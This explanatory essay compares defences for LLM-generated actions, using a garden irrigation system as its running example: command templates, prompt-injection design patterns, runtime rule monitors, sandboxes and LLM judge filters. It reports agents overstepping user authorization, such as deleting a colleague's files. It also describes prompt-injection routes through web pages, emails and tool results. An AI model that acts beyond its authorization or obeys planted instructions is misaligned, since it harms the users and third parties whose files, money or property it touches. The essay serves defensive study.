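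Programs for industrial controllers also provide the best measure of how much a guarantee against crashes would help. A controller repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,020 attempts by five models, including GPT-5.5, to write such programs, and compared their outputs with a reference program's after every scan. Only 0.03% of the attempts, about two programs, compiled and then failed to start or crashed. Another 12.39%, nearly 750 programs, ran to the end but behaved wrongly.

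In one of these, GPT-4o had to write a program that stores four bits and, on each signal, shifts them one place and adds a new bit at the start. Its program copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new bit overwrote all four. Starting from 1111 with a new 0, the program should have produced 0111 but produced 0000. Two scans later, a reset cleared everything and the outputs were correct again. A test that checked only the final scan would have missed this error and 97 others in a set of 157 such failures.

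To catch such errors during generation, a decoder needs rules about the program's results. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen and colleagues sketch a decoder that checks a postcondition, which must hold when a function ends, and an invariant, which must hold throughout. For the tomatoes, the postcondition could be that zone 2 has received ten minutes of water and the other zones none. A decoder with that rule would block `water 1 for 10`. But a person or program must first derive the rule from the same request that the model misread.

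## Which harms a fixed set of actions prevents

A developer who can't write down what every request should achieve can still aim for something weaker, which is that the model's mistakes do no damage. The safety argument for a closed list of actions has three premises:

1. Every harmful outcome requires some action by the system.
2. No action on the list is harmful.
3. Only actions on the list can run.

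If all three hold, the system can't cause harm, however badly the model chooses.

A fixed set of actions works best against harms that require a kind of action outside the set. None of the garden's 120 commands can delete a file, send an email or read a password, so neither a model error nor a malicious user can make the system do any of those things. A general-purpose assistant has no such protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an assistant with a full shell might delete large numbers of files by accident.

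As before, the premise that only listed actions run depends on the executor receiving only rendered code. The premise that harm requires an action doesn't always hold, because doing too little can also cause harm, and a closed list can't prevent that. For example, if the assistant sends the tomatoes' water to zone 1 every day of a hot week, the tomatoes die because no command opened their valve.

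### Choosing an action without reading the result

A closed list of actions limits what prompt injection can achieve, but doesn't stop it. Suppose the garden assistant reads a weather website before it waters, and somebody has hidden an instruction on the page to water every bed for half an hour. If the model follows the instruction, it can only open valves, but that much water may still ruin the lettuces.

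Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design, the *action-selector pattern*, which closes this route. The model translates the user's request into one or more predefined calls, ordinary software runs them, and the results never go back to the model. In one example, a customer-service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or refer the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. The model never reads the order, so text in it can't influence what the model does next, even if the model would follow any instruction it read.

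The model still reads the user's message, which sometimes includes text the user has unknowingly pasted from a hostile website. Such text can make the model pick the wrong action, though not an unlisted one. If the model also has to write a reply, the software can first remove the user's message from the model's input so that instructions in the message can't influence the reply.

The pattern makes an assistant much less useful for some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to find all tax-related PDF files and move them into one folder. A language model is good at this because it can recognize a tax document from its contents, but under the action-selector pattern it can't read them. The developer has to write the search in ordinary code, which loses most of the benefit of using a language model. The pattern is less limiting in the garden example, where the developer can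 support "Water the driest bed" by adding a command `water_driest(minutes)`, whose fixed code compares the moisture sensors.

Other patterns give the model more freedom. In *plan-then-execute*, the model writes a complete list of calls before it reads any outside text, and can't add to the list later. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change what the email contains. *Code-then-execute* has the same weakness, though the model writes a short program instead of a list.

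Neither pattern requires a developer to approve each action in advance, so the model may commit to a dangerous plan. An agent that plans to use only `find` and `mv`, the standard commands for finding and moving files, could still put private files on a public drive if planted text influences which files it moves.

Another option is to have a second model, with no tools, read the outside text and return only a value from a short list. In the garden example, this model could read the weather page and return either `rain` or `dry`. An instruction hidden on the page could then, at worst, make the model return the wrong word.

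### Harmless commands that do damage

None of these patterns deals with the request "Flood zone 3". The earlier loop of 48 half-hour waterings uses only listed commands and still ruins the bed over 24 hours. A developer who reviews the 120 commands one at a time may reasonably judge them all harmless, since half an hour of water doesn't harm lettuces. The developer can't review every sequence, because 120 commands make 14,400 ordered pairs and more than 1.7 million sequences of three.

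A single command can also do damage at the wrong moment. `open_valve(4, 10)` is usually harmless, but not while the pipe to zone 4 is disassembled. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. In two recorded runs, an agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions, and in the other it goes to an account that appears only in an email, where an attacker put it. The final call alone isn't enough to determine which payment is legitimate.

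Robots have the same problem with movement. Driving to a doorway is normally harmless, but a robot that stops there during an emergency may block the exit. The developer can't remove the driving command without making the robot useless. Some harm comes only after the action has finished, for example when someone trips over an object the robot put down.

### Text that another program interprets

A slot that accepts free text can let in actions that the developer never listed. Suppose the garden gains a command that stores a note in the household's log, and the template builds an instruction for the database by joining pieces of text:

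```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO log VALUES ('" + note + "')")
```

The database receives a single string that doesn't mark which characters came from the developer and which from the model. An apostrophe in the note, as in "Gran's herbs", ends the quoted text early, and the database reads the rest of the note as part of the instruction. In some systems, a carefully written note could therefore erase the log. The shell carries a similar risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even if an assistant may use only specific commands such as `find`, text that the software hasn't properly cleaned could still cause arbitrary code to run.

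The classic remedy for databases is a parameterized query:

```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO log VALUES (?)", (note,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database interprets the instruction separately from the note and treats the note only as text, so an apostrophe has no special effect. For other programs, the nearest equivalent is to pass each input as a separate argument instead of building a line for the shell to interpret. That isn't always enough, because some programs treat certain arguments as instructions. For example, `find` has an option that deletes every file it finds.

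A parameterized query also protects only the database. If a language model later summarizes the log, an instruction inside a note can reach that model as a prompt injection. Allowing no free text in the slot avoids both problems. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest recording a patient's symptoms in a structured form without free text, which would leave no room for planted instructions. The garden's log could likewise offer a list of notes such as "soil dry" and "leaves yellow", but users could record only what the developer had anticipated.

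### Rules about earlier actions

Harms from repeated or badly timed actions need a different remedy. Defenders of fixed actions can reply that software can record earlier actions and apply rules to the whole sequence, rather than judge each command alone.

Robotics researchers tried this early on. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a software module that checks each action a language model proposes for a robot. It works as follows:

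1. A person writes the rules in English, such as "you can visit hallway at most three times".
2. A language model translates each rule into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order of events.
3. An expert checks the translations.
4. Software combines the rules into one finite automaton, whose states record what matters about the past.
5. Before each action, the software follows the matching arrow. If the action would break a rule, or leave no way to satisfy the rules later, the software blocks it and tells the model why.

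For the hallway rule, the automaton needs four states, for zero, one, two and three visits, and it blocks the fourth visit.

Yang and colleagues tested the module with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only movement between rooms, and another also covered handling objects. They then gave a physical robot two tasks with up to ten rules each. The table shows how often the robot kept every rule and how often it completed the task.

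| Method | Moving between rooms | Handling objects | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% kept, 90% completed | 30% kept, 94% completed | Not tested |
| Rules in the prompt only | 56% kept, 100% completed | 56% kept, 100% completed | 34% kept, 98% completed |
| Safety chip, unchecked translations | 84% kept, 76% completed | 94% kept, 88% completed | Not tested |
| Safety chip, expert-checked translations | 100% kept, 98% completed | 100% kept, 98% completed | 100% kept, 98% completed |

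Rules in the prompt became less effective as their number grew. With more than five rules, the physical robot never followed them all under this method, while a comparison system that wrote its plans as code followed them all in 40% of runs. When the expert did not check the translated rules, mistranslations let violations through and blocked legitimate work, so the translation method depends heavily on the expert.

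The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design. Yang and colleagues assumed that the software always had accurate information about the room and, for the robot test, also that the checked translations were right and nothing broke. Many of the rules were unrelated to danger, such as one that made the robot turn on a coffee machine before picking up a book. The experiment therefore shows that software can enforce rules about sequences, but not that people can write rules that prevent harm. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, still counts formal rules enforced during execution among the most rigorous defences.

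### Refunds, orders and clocks

Newer systems apply the same idea to tool calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules while the model generates each call. One rule for an online shop is that the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. If *P* is the call that opens an order and *P*′ the call that identifies the customer, the core of the rule is

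∀*t* [ call(*t*) = *P* ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t* : call(*t*′) = *P*′ ].

Whenever the agent makes call *P* at step *t*, it must have made call *P*′ at an earlier step *t*′. Further conditions require that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to this customer. The solver Z3 checks whether the record so far, with the proposed call added, could still be extended into a sequence that obeys every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With commercial models, whose token probabilities it can't fully access, Agent-C checks each finished call and prompts the model again if the call fails.

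On 115 ordinary retail tasks without Agent-C, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B followed the shop's policy 37.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.0%. With Agent-C, both always followed it. In 17 other tasks, a customer pressed for something the policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of these and completed the forbidden goal in five without Agent-C, but did neither with it.

The agents also completed more ordinary tasks. Qwen3-32B's completion rate rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 76.5% to 80.5%. Part of this gain comes simply from obeying the policy, because a task counted as complete only if the agent had done so. Averaged over retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

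Agent-C's guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. Suppose the garden has separate commands for opening and closing a valve, and a rule that every opening must lead to a closing. The check succeeds after the valve opens because an acceptable continuation exists, but nothing forces the model to write it. If the model stops early, Agent-C can report that the record may break the rules, but the water is still running. The rules also work only if the software's information is current. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data their tools use. In the garden, that assumption fails when somebody waters the lettuces with a hose.

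Rules about the order of actions alone can't express a limit such as thirty minutes of water a day, because that requires measuring time. Kekatos and colleagues use a logic that includes elapsed time, and one of their rules permits at most two operations of a device within six hours. In their test log, a device operates at hours 0, 2 and 5, and the software flags only the third operation. It doesn't flag later operations that are far enough apart, although the command is the same.

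That rule would allow each garden valve at most eight half-hour waterings a day. This cuts the maximum watering time from 24 hours a day to four, which is still too much for lettuces. A limit on total watering minutes would work better, provided the software carries the count over from one program to the next.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote the timed logs themselves, because the three collections of recorded agent behaviour they examined contained no real times. Their logs show that such rules can work, but not how often they would prevent damage in practice. The recordings do show that imprecise rules cause false alarms. A general set of rules that required approval before any risky type of action flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on one GPT-4o agent, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals for that agent, so in effect the rules flagged every risky action.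 For banking, a narrower rule flagged only payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in the customer's earlier account data. It reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Rules about sequences of actions still have to cover the right danger. One approach is to write general rules and have a language model adapt them to the situation. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts with broad rules such as not harming people. A model that isn't given the user's request applies these rules to a current map of the robot's surroundings. When a person appears on the map, for example, it can add a rule against driving into that spot. Other software then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules and replaces a plan that breaks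 them.

In simulation, the unguarded robot planner carried out 92.3% of harmful requests designed to get past its refusals. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The remaining failures occurred when the model wrote unsuitable rules, for instance when it had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The unguarded planner refused 98.75% of harmful requests that were stated directly. An output format with no room for refusal would remove that protection.

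Results were much worse on a different set of hazards. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard and another rule-based system, SELP, on 100 unsafe commands. RoboGuard accepted 39 and SELP accepted 26. Obi and colleagues argue that such checks catch what an engineer thought to look for and are "structurally blind to everything else". The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RoboGuard, because Ravichandran and colleagues designed it to check a robot's plans as its map changes, while this test scored decisions made before anything ran.

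Obi and colleagues' own system, SafeGate, first has a language model list the hazards of a command, including any that the result might create later. It then matches each hazard to an entry in a library written by people. If a hazard has no entry, the command doesn't run until somebody adds one. For accepted commands, the library supplies three kinds of condition, shown here with examples from the garden:

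| Condition | When the software checks it | Garden example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Before a particular action | Nobody is working on the pipe |
| Invariant | After every action | Zone 3 has had at most 30 minutes of water today |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | The leak sensor has detected water |

If a condition fails, SafeGate stops the robot and rejects all further actions. This is sensible for a robot arm that should stay still, but in a garden with separate commands for opening and closing valves, SafeGate could also reject the command that turns the water off.

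SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, given only a prompt asking it to judge each command, also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate was therefore mainly more useful than the plain model and mainly safer than the rule-based systems. Obi and colleagues wrote the first version of the hazard library and tested this stage on artificial tasks, so results could be worse in an unfamiliar home. Fixed rules make the final decision, but they can act only on what the language model reports. If the model's report omits the person repairing the pipe to zone 4, SafeGate will not add the guard, and the valve will open during the repair.

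## Sandboxes and output filters compared with templates

A closed list of commands works only when someone can decide in advance which actions the model may need. The developer of the free-Python garden can't do that, because nobody knows what the next program will contain. Output filters and sandboxes are defences that can handle unforeseen code.

The three defences act at different times and on different information. A developer fixes a template before anyone makes a request. A filter checks the finished program and can also take the request into account. A sandbox responds only to what the program tries to do as it runs, such as opening a file.

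### How a sandbox works

A program must go through the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. In a basic sandbox, the operating system runs the code as a separate process with a short list of permissions and refuses everything else. A stronger sandbox puts the code on a separate machine, often a virtual one, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run workloads on isolated machines and to use separate ones for users who must not share data.

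The usual limits cover files, network connections, running time and memory. In the free-Python garden, the developer could let the program read only the sensor records, not the household's photographs or passwords, and contact only the valve controller. A memory limit would stop a faulty program from freezing the machine, and a time limit of 40 minutes would end a loop that otherwise runs forever. But unlike the proof for sLua scripts, a time limit doesn't ensure that a program finishes its work, and if it stops the program between opening a valve and closing it, the water keeps running.

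Makers of coding agents now build sandboxes into their products. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, which uses existing features of Linux and macOS. Commands can change files only in the current project folder, and all network traffic passes through a program outside the sandbox that checks its destination. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Anthropic argues that each limit depends on the other, since code with network access could send out any file it can read, and code with free access to files could undo the network limit. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests for permission by 84%.

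OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex, the company's coding agent, which shares its name with an older OpenAI model. In the first, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the second, the default for local work, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the project folder without approval, but it has no network access unless the user turns it on. The third mode removes the sandbox.

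A sandbox needs upkeep because each new task may require a new permission. It also can't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. A watering program needs access to the valve controller, and a sandbox that grants this access lets the program water the lettuces for thirty minutes instead of the tomatoes for ten, as intended.

### Filters and their two kinds of error

A filter can err by letting bad code through, called a *miss*, or by blocking good code, called a *false block*. The miss rate is the share of bad code that gets through, and the false-block rate is the share of good code that is blocked. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, since one that blocks all code has a miss rate of zero.

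The simplest filters search for forbidden patterns. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) searched 16 AI-written programs for four insecure practices, such as passwords written into the code. All ten warnings were false, and several flagged code that defended against the listed practices. A second search, with a longer list, found real faults in the same files. The worst, which the first list did not cover, was a debugging console left on in a web application, which could have let an outsider run code on the server.

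A list of permitted functions blocks everything not on it, including anything the developer didn't think of. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) describes a debugging assistant that uses such a list. The assistant lets a language model issue commands to a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values. Those commands can contain arbitrary code, so for Python the software checks that every function they call is on the list, which the user can change. For languages such as C and C++, where it is harder to trace where code comes from, the software rejects every command that calls a function, which is safer but prevents some useful inspections. ChatDBG also shows its proposed repairs to the programmer instead of applying them.

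Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by parsing it into a syntax tree. In the earlier program that opened a valve and then crashed, a static check could find that no line gives `minutes` a value and block the program before any water flowed. Type checkers and AGDecode's solver are also static analyses, and both are easier to apply to finished code than to partial code. But Turing's proof implies that an analysis that catches every endless program must also block some programs that would finish.

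### Code as Policies

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, combined a weak form of all three defences in an early system for robots. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, and a model writes Python that the robot runs. The system works as follows:

1. The prompt contains import lines that show which functions exist, and example instructions paired with the code that carries them out.
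2. Software checks the model's code for import statements, for names that begin with two underscores, and for calls to `exec` and `eval`. Those two functions run a piece of text as code, so a check beforehand can't establish what they will do.
3. Python runs the code with two dictionaries, which are tables of names. One holds the functions the code may call. The other starts empty and collects whatever the code defines.

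The first step works like the skeleton for the windscreen wipers, because the examples guide the model but it can still depart from them. The second step is a filter based on forbidden patterns. The third resembles a sandbox because the code receives only chosen functions, but it still runs inside the main program instead of in a separate process. None of the steps limits time or memory.

This freedom let the robot do things outside a fixed list of skills. Earlier planners could move a drinks can "a bit to the right" only if somebody had already built a skill for it. With Code as Policies, the model could write code that read the gripper's position and added ten centimetres. If that code called a function that didn't exist, the system could have the model write the function too.

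None of the three steps checks whether the numbers the model chooses are sensible. In one example, the model wrote code that moved a robot to the right at a speed of 0.1 until it saw an apple. Asked to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", the model chose a speed of 0.2 in the opposite direction. That was a sensible reading, but a speed of 2 would have used the same permitted function and passed the same checks. Liang and colleagues also tested the system on simulated tabletop tasks that differed from the examples in its prompt. It completed 80% of those with many steps and 62% of those that required spatial reasoning. They acknowledge that their approach assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they can't tell beforehand whether a response will be correct.

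A limit on each movement would catch the speed of 2. Kumar (2026), in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, applies one to a simulated robot arm whose control code Claude Code rewrites between attempts. Software first compiles the new code in isolation and returns to the previous version if it fails. While the code runs, the software *clamps* every movement, replacing a value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. For a movement *x* along one axis, the arm receives

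max(−2, min(*x*, 2)).

If the code stops with an error, the arm receives a movement of zero.

The final version of the code succeeded in 91% of attempts at the arm's hardest task, stacking one cube on another. In the other 9%, the gripper touched the lower cube on the way down and pushed it out of place. A clamp can limit the size of each movement, but not where a series of movements leads. It can also hide mistakes. In the garden, a clamp from 1 to 30 minutes would turn 300 minutes into 30 and -5 minutes into 1, and either way the water would run for a time nobody had requested.

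### A second model as judge

Patterns and ranges can't capture a rule such as "keep away from crowds", so developers increasingly have a second language model judge whether the code is safe. *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?* (Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a simulated drone. GPT-4o wrote the flight code, and a second copy labelled it safe or unsafe under Australian rules, such as flying no higher than 120 metres and staying at least 30 metres from people. The study tested this copy with and without the rules in its prompt, and with and without extra training on labelled examples. The table shows the second copy's errors on 40 unsafe and 40 safe programs.

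| Judge | Unsafe programs allowed | Safe programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no rules | 36 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, with rules | 24 | 0 |
| Extra training, no rules | 12 | 22 |
| Extra training, with rules | 12 | 12 |

The two judges that had the rules each made 24 errors, but of different kinds. One never interrupted a safe flight but allowed most of the unsafe ones. Althobaiti and colleagues prefer the other because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a crash. Neither judge made errors on the altitude rule, which ordinary software could have checked by comparing two numbers, and both did worst on the rules about people.

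That test was small and used an old model, but the same trade-off appears in current products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that decides whether Claude Code may run a command without asking the user. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has blocked. Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

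In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

People who approve commands by hand may catch fewer dangerous ones than the filter does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the filter blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful than real users because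 they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started with this filter by November 2026.

Filters do much worse when a command looks ordinary but affects the wrong thing. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the filters in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague. The agent proposes deleting the colleague's files too, and the filter approves. Across all tasks, the three filters approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed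 to have authorized.

The reason was mostly missing information. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the rule to each request, for instance that the agent may delete only the user's own files, and ran the filters on the same actions again.

| Filter | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
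|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the judge did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code had no fewer misses with a stronger judge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused to answer in every case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

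These tests somewhat favour the added sentences, because Yang and colleagues derived them from the benchmark's answers, whereas a real user may not realize that a colleague's files are in the folder. The samples were also small, with 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. But stating the rules did prevent errors that the filters had been missing. When the researchers ran the tasks again with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

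### Judging what a command does

A filter may also lack information about what a command will do on a particular computer. Programmers often type `make clean` to delete a project's temporary files, but the command runs whatever instructions the project's files define under the name `clean`. In one project, these might delete only temporary files, and in another they might mistakenly delete the source code as well. A filter that checks only the text of the command can't distinguish between the two cases.

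*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that puts the filter after the sandbox. Caper saves a copy of the working environment, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

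To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that also destroyed a file the user needed. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any filter, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With filters that judged the text of requests and commands, between 62.7% and 94.1% did, depending on which of the five filters was used. Caper reduced the rate to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. Without the report, the same judge blocked 61.8% of the safe versions because it treated anything it couldn't inspect as suspicious.

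The gap was smaller on 682 more varied tasks. Harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper, 14.8% to 18.8% with the text-based filters, and 19.7% with no filter. One of the text-based filters was Claude Code's, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the judge, so its scores don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper's checks took about three seconds each, roughly as long as the same judge needed without a report.

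The method works only for effects that the software can undo. Caper can restore a deleted file from a saved copy, but it can't undo watering a lettuce bed. A garden version would have to run each program with a simulated valve controller first and show the judge which valves would have opened, and for how long.

### The garden under three defences

The table applies a template, a filter and a sandbox separately to the four garden requests and to two faults of the free-Python version. The template is the closed set of 120 commands. The filter may use a list of permitted functions, static analysis or a second model that also reads the request. The sandbox allows contact only with the valve controller.

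| What happens | Template | Filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to water the tomatoes in zone 2, the model waters zone 1 | Allows it | A second model may notice; other filters allow it | Allows it |
| Asked to soak "the beds by the wall", the model waters only zone 4, but the person meant both beds | Allows it | Will probably allow it | Allows it |
| Asked for "minus blue minutes", the model waters zone 2 for one minute | Allows it | A second model may block it | Allows it |
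| Asked to flood zone 3, the model waters it for half an hour 48 times | Allows every command | A check on total minutes blocks it; a second model may take the request as permission | A time limit ends a single long program |
| The program also deletes the household's photographs | Rules it out | Blocks it if a rule covers it or a model recognizes it | Blocks it |
| The program opens a valve, then crashes | Rules it out if the fixed part is correct | Static analysis can find the missing value | Leaves the water running |
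| Main cost | No actions beyond the list | False blocks, delay and a fee for each check | Setting up permissions for each new task |

The template and the sandbox work best against the harm involving the photographs, which requires access that watering doesn't. They don't prevent the harms in the first two rows, because watering the wrong bed takes the same access as watering the right one.

A second model is more likely to catch the tomato error, since the request names zone 2 and the code names zone 1. But it can compare the code only with what the person wrote, and the request for "the beds by the wall" doesn't show that this person meant both beds. The second model could block every request with more than one reading, but it would also block many correct commands. None of the three defences can detect a valid command that fits the request's words but not what the person meant.

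Adding more defences doesn't solve this. In the case of the beds by the wall, every defence lacks the same fact, so they tend to miss the same harmful programs. Two defences that each missed 10% of harmful programs would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent.

### Using them together

For other harms, the defences complement one another, and existing products combine them to offset each other's drawbacks. OpenAI lets Codex work freely inside its sandbox and can have a model, instead of the user, review requests to go beyond it. The filter then has fewer requests to review and causes less delay. ChatDBG lets users switch off its check on functions when the whole system already runs in an isolated environment. This allows the inspections the check had blocked and leaves only the sandbox to protect everything outside it.

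In the garden example, the developer could run free-form Python in a sandbox and require all output to fit a template. The Python could analyse a year of sensor records in any way the model chose, but to water anything it would have to send one of the 120 commands to the developer's small program outside the sandbox. That program would close each valve, even if the Python had crashed, and limit the lettuces to thirty minutes of water a day. A second model could read the request and the proposed commands and refer doubtful cases to a person. The action-selector pattern would be stricter because it keeps results from the model, but the model could then not use the records to choose a command.

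A template is the wrong choice for the analysis itself, because nobody can list the useful programs in advance. For example, the agent programming Kumar's robot arm wrote seven versions of code for stacking cubes that never succeeded, however it adjusted the movements. It then found that the code for turning camera images into positions had a wrong sign in one formula and used a matrix that didn't suit the images. Correcting both errors raised the success rate to 45%, and further changes brought it to 91%. A template with slots only for speed and height would not have let the agent correct either error.

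A household might ask why the garden bed in zone 4 stays dry. The model may need to compare moisture readings with the weather, look for a faulty sensor, or estimate how much water the old pipe delivers. None of this requires opening a valve, so the developer can let the model write unrestricted Python, with a read-only copy of the records and no connection to the irrigation controller.

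## Ambiguous requests and valid code for the wrong reading

If someone asks for a good soak for "the beds by the wall" and means both beds, a command that waters only the bed in zone 4 can still get through templates, filters and sandboxes. To measure how often models make this kind of mistake, researchers need a testable definition of ambiguity.

### When two readings differ

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define an ambiguous request formally, as one with two plausible readings, *I* and *J*, and some input *x* for which

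*I*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*x*),

where *I*(*x*) is the output that reading *I* calls for. One such input is enough, even if the readings agree on every other. In the garden, it doesn't matter whether "the tomatoes" means the plants or the bed they grow in, because the system opens valve 2 either way.

Their benchmark, Orchid, covers four types of ambiguity. *Lexical* ambiguity comes from a single word. One task asks for all the strings that contain a given "pattern", which could be literal text or a regular expression:

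```python
[s for s in strings if pattern in s]            # literal text
[s for s in strings if re.search(pattern, s)]   # regular expression
```

With the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" and the pattern `a*`, the first line returns nothing, because none of the strings contains an asterisk. The second returns all four, because `a*` stands for any number of a's, including none. (Yang and colleagues list only the first three, but Python also finds a match in "b".)

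*Syntactic* ambiguity comes from the grammar of a sentence. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" could refer to the sorted list or the original one:

```python
list(dict.fromkeys(sorted(items)))   # from the sorted list
list(dict.fromkeys(items))           # from the original list
```

For [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1], the results are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [4, 3, 1, 2, 5].

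*Semantic* ambiguity comes from a phrase that has more than one meaning in its context. Lahiri's example of removing duplicates is of this type, and Orchid has a similar task:

```python
[n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]   # drop every repeated number
list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                    # keep one copy of each
```

Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the first line returns [1, 3, 5] and the second returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

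*Vagueness* comes from a missing detail. One task asks for "the product of the digits" of a number without specifying which digits:

```python
math.prod(int(d) for d in str(n))                      # all digits
math.prod(int(d) for d in str(n) if int(d) % 2 == 1)   # odd digits only
```

For 3526, the two readings give 180 and 15. Few people would think of the second reading, but it is the intended one in the original task. The definition therefore depends on people's judgment of which readings are plausible.

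In the request to give the beds by the wall a good soak, "the beds by the wall" is semantically ambiguous and "a good soak" is vague.

### Why a template accepts both readings

The argument that a template can't settle an ambiguous request has four steps:

1. The request has two plausible readings. One calls for `open_valve(4, 20)`, and the other calls for that command and `open_valve(1, 20)`.
2. Both outputs use only commands from the developer's list.
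3. The template tests the output alone. It treats `open_valve(4, 20)` the same way whatever the person asked for or meant.
4. The template therefore accepts either output, and its acceptance is no evidence of which one the person wanted.

Stricter checks, such as type rules and proofs that a program terminates, have the same limit because they apply only to the code. This is one reason enforcing types improved correctness so little. A developer could add a rule that rejects one of the two outputs, but it would also reject that output for people who want it. Even a filter that also uses the request can't determine which output the user wants, because two people can type the same sentence and mean different things.

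### What a narrow template can do

One argument for templates is that a narrow one leaves less room for misunderstanding. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* gives an example from Ansible, a language for managing computers remotely. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote computer, from the administrator's computer to the remote one, or from the remote one to the administrator's. If the template allows only copies within the remote computer, the model can't choose either of the other two.

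In the garden example, the developer could replace the number of minutes with two settings, `light` for five minutes and `soak` for twenty. "A good soak" then has only one possible translation. This works well because most people don't mind whether a soak lasts twenty minutes or thirty, and those who do can learn what the setting means.

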